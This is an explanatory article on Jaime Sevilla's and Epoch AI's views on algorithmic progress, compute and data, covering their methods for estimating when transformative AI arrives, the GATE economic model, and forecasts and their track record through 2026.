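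Companies now spend heavily on data, as Sevilla had expected. Anson Ho of Epoch AI writes in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it. Some of the money goes to reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. But these tasks do not replace pre-training, because a model that never succeeds at them gets no reward to learn from. Beren Millidge points out in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that reinforcement learning began to work partly because language models had become good enough to solve some problems at the first attempt.

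There is less evidence about synthetic text for pre-training. Patel and Han say that leading companies obviously use it widely, but they did not test whether it can enlarge a body of text without making the model worse. If it can't, they expect pre-training progress to stall. Records of people doing their jobs may also be scarce. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every occupation, which could take years to collect, and concludes that such shortages would slow progress but not stop it.

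Sevilla's judgment that compute matters more has held up so far. In May 2026, he and Emberson wrote about a shortage of computing capacity.

### How to measure better algorithms

The obvious way to measure algorithmic progress is to train an old design and a new one to the same score and compare how many operations each needed. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in 2020 and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so the compute needed halved about every 15 months.

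Sevilla told Hear This Idea that this method understates progress, because newer designs do best on tasks too large for AlexNet. His colleagues Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu instead used statistics to estimate how the old designs would have performed if they had been larger. By their estimate, the compute needed for image recognition halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold drop each year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the idea to text, with Sevilla as a co-author. They gathered test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law with the date added:

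**error = (A / N^α) × e^(−at) + (B / D^β) × e^(−bt)**

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. The other values come from the fit. The error falls as the model or its training set grows, and also over time, which stands in for every improvement in method. The researchers estimated that 8.4 months of better methods reduced the error as much as doubling compute, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is equivalent to 2.7x more compute a year (range 1.8x to 6.3x), which Sevilla rounds to 3x.

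For 2014 to 2023, the researchers estimated a compute saving of about 22,000-fold. This is a rough extrapolation rather than a saving they observed between two actual models, and the 8.4-month rate alone would give only about 7,500-fold over nine years. The compute used grew about a millionfold over the same period, and they attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to scale.

The true uncertainty is wider than the published range. Bigger models tend to be newer, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from that of date. The estimate also relies on the assumption that all developers are equally skilled at any given time. Ho has since written that this assumption could have made his estimate of the growth rate as much as nine times too high, a point he credits to Parker Whitfill. With updated data, the 95% range runs from 1.5x to 64x a year.

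Sevilla offered Filan a simpler check. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy guessed that GPT-2 cost about $100,000 to train in 2019, and five years later he trained an equivalent for about $700, a 140-fold saving. Hardware improving by 35% a year accounts for about 4.5x of that, and better methods account for the remaining 32x, or 2x a year. GPT-2 was a small model, which may be why the rate is lower than 3x.

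### Do the gains depend on scale?

The formula assumes that a new method saves the same share of compute in a small model as in a large one. Sevilla thought this was probably wrong, and he called scale dependence, the way savings vary with model size, "the bane of my existence". His example was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It replaced recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time. The transformer might improve faster as it grows but outperform the older design only above a certain size, so a small project would do better with a recurrent network. A company training a frontier model might therefore gain enormously from methods that are of little use to a university.

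Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first by removing improvements one at a time from a small transformer, including newer activation functions and ways of encoding word order. Most were worth less than 2x. Together, all the changes they tested, including the transformer itself, gave 7.9x over an older recurrent network, less than the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

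Then they trained both designs at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9x at a low level of performance to 29x at a higher one. Extending the curves to the scale of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, they estimated these savings:

- **From the recurrent network to an early transformer:** 352x
- **From older training recipes to the Chinchilla ratio:** 3.7x
- **All other improvements:** 2.6x

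Together these multiply to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, the two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, the total saving might be only 20x, which is less than hardware gained in a decade.

This supports Sevilla's suspicion, but the experiments were tiny. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 depends on extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias towards large scale as conclusively established, but experiments on models this small can't establish it conclusively.

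To study the role of data, Patel and Han combined model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed by 12x and better designs by 3.7x. Using both cut it by only about 15x, or 1.57x a year. Much of what Ho and colleagues counted as algorithmic progress may therefore be better selection of text, which their method could not separate from better use of it. But small models have little capacity to spare for useless text, so careful selection may matter less for the larger models at the frontier. Patel and Han also note that many of the design changes were valuable because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment at this scale can't measure.

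### What is left of 3x a year

Studies that compare benchmark scores generally find faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits capability scores against compute, using Meta's Llama models to set the relationship between the two. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling price of running open models and removes the share due to cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reaches each capability level with the least compute. Ho's best guess in 2026, which he presents as his own view and not Epoch's, includes post-training.

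| Source | What it covers | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | small models, pre-training | 1.6x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | pre-training, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1x |
| Ho and colleagues | pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7x |
| *The Price of Progress* | running open models | 3x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | capability scores | 4x–8x |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | all training | 10x (80% range 2x–50x) |
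| MIRI | catching up with earlier models | 60x |

The highest figure is so high partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. Estimates usually leave out the compute that went into the large model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Distillation helps a company that is catching up much more than one training the most capable model so far.

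The best-supported range for algorithmic progress in frontier pre-training is 2x to 3x a year, and small projects have probably gained less. Including post-training could raise the figure well above 3x, but developers publish too little about it for anyone to measure the trend. If most of the pre-training gain depends on scale, it would shrink when compute growth slows, so forecasters could not multiply 4x from compute by 3x from algorithms and extend both indefinitely. Ho cautions against relying too heavily on scale as an explanation, because models improved a great deal in the year to February 2026 while training compute grew little. He thinks better data explain that improvement more easily.

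## How does he get from compute to dates for transformative AI and the speed of takeoff?

Sevilla estimates how much training compute transformative AI would need, then projects when developers will have that much. He trusts the projection far more than the estimate. In 2023 his median date was around 2043. By 2025 he thought the most likely date for AI to be able to do every cognitive task was about 2034, but his median was potentially a decade later.

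### From FLOP to capability

Compute predicts some measures of performance much better than others. Sevilla told Hear This Idea that when inputs grow exponentially, technical measures such as prediction error improve in a straight line. Results on tests with a yes-or-no answer can change suddenly. A program may start recognising a cat in a picture from one version to the next, although the probability it gives to "cat" has been rising steadily. A forecaster can extrapolate that probability, but most useful work has no such measure. Sevilla told Filan that his colleague David Owen had reviewed the research on which jobs AI would automate first, and that the studies all disagreed with one another. He therefore called matching capabilities to an exact number of FLOP "a very rough job".

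In 2023 Sevilla compared Epoch's compute projection with two estimates of biological computation from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Near the end of the 2020s, the largest training runs would use as much computation as a human does in learning from birth to adulthood. Between 2070 and 2080, they would use as much as evolution did to produce humans, though he trusted an extrapolation that long "very little or not at all".

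The lifetime figure is probably too low, because babies inherit a great deal through their genes and then learn from a culture that took thousands of years to build. The evolution figure is probably too high, because engineers should be able to do better than natural selection. Sevilla told Filan he would put the evolution figure at about 10^40 FLOP, or as much as 10^43 if life on Earth had been lucky. He said that with that much compute, only the techniques could still be missing.

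Cotra's own median for transformative AI was around 2050. Sevilla's was earlier because her model didn't account for partly capable AI helping with research and attracting investment. His colleagues' estimates in 2023 ranged from 12 to 100 years away.

### The Direct Approach

Epoch's own method, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2023, uses text instead of biology. They estimated how much compute a model would need before a human judge could no longer tell its scientific writing from an expert's. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law:

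**error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β**

N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens, and E is the error that no model can remove, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The rest of the error measures how much the model's text differs from human text, and so how much evidence each token gives a judge. As the model grows, the judge has to read more text to be sure whether a human or the model wrote it.

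Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* adds two guesses from a staff poll. The first is that the AI should be able to keep up the imitation for 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, a range based on the length of a scientific paper. The second is that a human judge needs about 53 times as many tokens as a perfect judge to detect the imitation.

The following worked example, which is not Epoch's, combines these numbers. An average paper has about 5,600 tokens, so a perfect judge would need 5,600 / 53, or about 106 tokens. To be 90% sure, the judge needs odds of 9 to 1, whose natural logarithm is about 2.2. The removable error must therefore fall to 2.2 / 106, or about 0.021 per token. With Epoch's central values for the scaling law, the model that reaches this error with the least compute has 19 trillion parameters and 19 quadrillion training tokens, and training it takes about 2 × 10^30 FLOP.

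The result is extremely sensitive to the guesses. Doubling the length of the text multiplies the compute by about 90. Epoch AI puts the human judge's handicap between 10 and 290, and calls it perhaps the most subjective number in the model. Going from one end of that range to the other changes the compute by more than nine orders of magnitude. The example also needs nearly 50 times as many tokens as the public web could supply.

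Filan quoted the method's results as 10^30 to 3 × 10^35 FLOP and asked whether the shortage of text meant that scaling could not reach those levels. Sevilla replied that the figures were an upper bound, because a model can write something useful long before it can imitate a person perfectly. He also expected companies to find more data.

The interactive model turns the compute requirement into dates by multiplying projected spending by the FLOP a dollar buys and by the gains from better algorithms. It also lowers the requirement because it is an upper bound, so 10^32 FLOP becomes 10^30. The median date for transformative AI was 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch warned that these results were not its authors' overall views, and Sevilla's own median was 14 years later than the model's.

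*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaced some of Epoch's inputs with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The model still implied transformative AI by 2070. But when asked directly, the same forecasters gave transformative AI less than a 20% chance of arriving by then. They probably disagreed with the compute threshold as well as Epoch's growth rates.

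### A range of ten orders of magnitude

By October 2024 Sevilla was using a much wider range. He told Filan that his estimate of the compute needed for AI that could work alongside people in the economy was roughly uniform between 10^26 and 10^36 FLOP. Models had nearly reached the bottom of the range without being able to do this. The top was well below evolution's 10^40 FLOP, and he said that above 10^36 FLOP a year the heat from the computers might melt the Earth. He expected the largest run to reach about 10^29 FLOP by 2030 and growth to slow after that.

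Sevilla did not turn this range into a probability for 2030, but one can be calculated from it. A run of 10^29 FLOP covers three of the ten orders of magnitude, which gives a 30% chance that it is enough. That figure leaves out algorithmic progress. If the range refers to 2024 methods, and algorithms improve by 3x a year, they add almost three more orders of magnitude by 2030 and raise the chance to nearly 60%.

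### GATE, an economic model of automation

A single compute threshold also leaves out what happens on the way to it. Partly capable AI earns money, which pays for more compute. In 2023 Sevilla said he was working on how to combine such effects with standard models of economic growth. Epoch's answer was *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which anyone can run online. It has three linked parts:

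1. **AI development:** Investment pays for chips, factories, data centres and research. Together these determine "effective compute", which is compute adjusted for better algorithms.
2. **Automation:** More compute for training increases the share of tasks AI can do. More compute for inference increases the number of digital workers doing them.
3. **The economy:** People, digital workers and capital produce output. Some of it goes back into AI, and the cycle repeats.

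The main outputs are year-by-year paths for economic growth, consumption, investment, the share of tasks automated, and the split of compute between training and inference. They depend heavily on the user's settings, such as how much the tasks still done by humans slow down the rest, or whether displaced workers find other jobs. Sevilla had told Filan that he hoped for pictures of the future that were "if not realistic, at least illustrative".

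Some of *GATE*'s simplifications affect its dates. It leaves out data shortages and treats algorithmic gains as equal at every scale, an assumption that later experiments have made doubtful. It also leaves out new kinds of work and productivity growth unrelated to AI.

Yafah Edelman's main objection to GATE was to how investment is set in the model. A planner chooses spending to maximise the value of consumption over time, and in the basic version it knows the future. If AI is going to automate most work, this planner invests huge sums well in advance. Edelman argued in the 2025 conversation with Sevilla that real investors are unsure whether AI deserves billions or trillions, and look at what it earns now. Her rough rule was that AI attracts ten times its current revenue in investment, and that the first further tenfold expansion takes a year and each one after that takes a year longer than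 the last, so a thousandfold expansion would take 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 years. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain and more cautious, but the planner still invests by weighing probabilities, which Edelman doubted real investors do.

### The forecast to 2040

In that Epoch AI conversation, the two extended current trends 15 years into the future. The transcript does not label the speakers, but context usually makes clear who is talking. Their scenario has three periods.

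AI companies' revenue was in the tens of billions of dollars and growing about threefold a year. Even if it only doubled each year, it would reach hundreds of billions by 2030, which Sevilla thought could raise US economic growth from 2% to 4% a year. His rule of thumb was that automating 1% of tasks in a year adds about one percentage point to growth that year. Sevilla and Edelman both expected AI to write nearly all code by 2030. Sevilla thought engineers would still review most commercial software, but Edelman thought review would become pointless once the AI's code was better than the engineers' own, and that customers would choose cheaper, unreviewed software.

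Sevilla's most likely date for AI doing every cognitive task as cheaply as a person was 2034. Edelman's usual answer was 2035, with a 90% range from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. Sevilla expected the models of 2030 to be very impressive but still weak at things evolution has made people good at, such as keeping track of a long plan. He guessed that closing this gap would take about 100 times more compute, which is half the roughly 10,000-fold jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 when measured in orders of magnitude. Starting from 10^29 FLOP, that means about 10^31, the midpoint of his 2024 range.

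He expected about 10% growth a year at that point. Epoch had estimated that tasks needing no physical presence take up about 30% of US working time. By his rule of thumb, raising growth from 2% to 10% means automating 8% of tasks a year, which would use up that 30% in less than four years. This is consistent with his claim that AI without robots could sustain 10% growth for "a few years".

**After 2035.** Growth of 30% a year would need robots. In the first episode of Epoch AI's podcast, Besiroglu and Ege Erdil make most of the economic argument for such growth. Doubling the economy's workers and machines should at least double its output, and new ideas would increase it further. Today nobody can use the extra output to buy more workers, so growth does not accelerate. AI would remove that limit. An H100 chip cost about $30,000, less than a typical US annual wage, and by some estimates performs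 as many operations as a brain. If software let it do a person's job, it could earn the price of a second chip within a year. Limits on land, energy and minerals would eventually stop the process. Even if AI could do all human work, including physical work, Besiroglu and Erdil put the chance of a tenfold acceleration in growth at only about 50%.

Sevilla and Edelman assumed a price of $100,000 per robot, which is at or below the bottom of the current range for humanoids, and those are still worse than people. At that price, $100 billion would buy a million robots and $10 trillion would buy 100 million. They thought it might take three years to go from a million to 100 million, which would put a large robot workforce in 2038. In the conversation, world car production was given as about 100,000 a year, but the real figure is around 90 million, which makes building robots on this scale look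 less far-fetched. They declined to forecast 2040 because their models no longer worked by then.

Sevilla stressed that 2034 was the most likely single date, not his median. He could think of more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up, and put his median "potentially a decade later", about where it had been in 2023.

### The forecasts against events

Sevilla made one "bold prediction" that came true within 14 months. He said that by 2030 AI would have done most of the work of solving a famous problem in mathematics or physics, with people pointing it in the right direction. Edelman added that she would not be very surprised if the problem were the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically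 well defined in four dimensions. Outside experts accepted it, although Douglas, Gross and colleagues complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it relied on. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis.

The result is weaker evidence of when AI will be able to do all cognitive work. In a 2025 discussion with Barnett for Epoch AI, Erdil argued that mathematics employs very few people and is only one of many things technology needs. He had been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics, but did not think this changed much.

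Coding is also ahead of schedule at the leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code. Call centres, another early target for automation in the 2025 conversation, have started to shrink but are still far from automated. Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Erdil, a cautious forecaster, thought in 2023 that leading AI companies might need ten years to reach annual revenue of $30–100 billion, but in 2025 he expected them to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The forecast of 4% growth is for 2030, so it can't be tested yet.

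### Would AI researchers speed up AI research?

In 2023 Sevilla guessed that AI would take five to ten years to go from doing 20% of remote work to doing all of it, though he did not rule out a faster takeoff. The speed depends largely on what limits AI research. If the limit is good ideas, many AIs working as researchers could improve algorithms very quickly, and the better algorithms would make them better researchers. If the limit is computing power for experiments, they would have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

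Sevilla thinks compute is a large part of what limits algorithmic progress. He told Filan he had heard, from staff and through rumours, that some AI companies held back from hiring researchers because each new one would use compute that the others needed. Researchers also have to test whether a technique still works in a large model, and those tests are the most expensive. In 2025, he and Edelman both thought it more likely that algorithmic progress depends on compute in this way. If so, and compute growth fell to a tenth of its current speed, algorithmic progress would slow about as much.

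More intelligence could still make better use of the same chips. A company with enough compute to test only ten ideas gains a lot from an AI that can predict which ten will work. Sevilla agreed but thought there was a limit to how well anyone can choose experiments. He guessed that replacing the whole population with people as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann might make progress twice as fast, but not 100 times. Edelman was less sure. If research turned out to need little experimental compute, she expected superintelligence almost immediately after companies automated AI research. Even then, the automated researchers would need chips to run on, so companies with more compute would have an advantage.

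Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. If gains depend on scale as much as Gundlach and colleagues found, small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones. On the other hand, Ho could not explain some recent progress by larger training runs, although companies' growing budgets for experiments may account for some of it. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its latest forecast mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Such a speed-up rules out a complete bottleneck, but one could still emerge as the number of AI researchers grows.

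### Longer and shorter timelines

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (November 2026) | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | probably 2027 |
| Sevilla (2025) | all cognitive tasks | most likely 2034, median potentially a decade later |
| Edelman (2025) | all cognitive tasks | 2035 |
| Barnett (2025) | capabilities sufficient for very rapid growth | 2035–2040 |
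| Erdil (2025) | any job that could be done remotely | about 2055 |

The milestones differ, and AI could replace AI researchers years before it could do everyone else's work. Even so, the AI Futures Project expects transformative AI much sooner than Sevilla does. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Erdil's long timeline rests on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy. Evolution has refined movement and perception over hundreds of millions of years, but has had almost no time to refine the skills used in chess or algebra. He told Barnett that AI had gone from hopeless to excellent at mathematics in five years without improving nearly as fast at carrying out plans and adapting when they fail. Most jobs depend on those abilities. Revenue growth had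 nevertheless persuaded him to shorten his estimate from 40 years to 30. Besiroglu, in the podcast's first episode, called full automation by 2030 "probably too soon", partly because real work can take weeks or months, while benchmark problems take hours.

### Risk and slowing down

Sevilla has no settled view on how fast AI should develop. He told Filan in 2024 that some days he thought society would be better off with more time, and other days he thought it should accept the risk and go faster. One reason to go faster, at least for a while, is that more capable AI might help researchers make AI safe. He was pleasantly surprised by governments' response to near-term risks, which he called mostly sensible. He found the danger of people losing control of AI much harder to think through.

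In 2023 Sevilla expected the years between useful AI and very powerful AI to be especially productive for safety research, because researchers could experiment on the less powerful systems. A short takeoff would leave them less time for those experiments.

Filan also asked whether Epoch's research might itself speed up AI. Sevilla said it did to some extent, because understanding AI better helps people build it. He thought the companies already knew most of what Epoch published, and that the possible harm had to be weighed against the benefit of a better-informed public.
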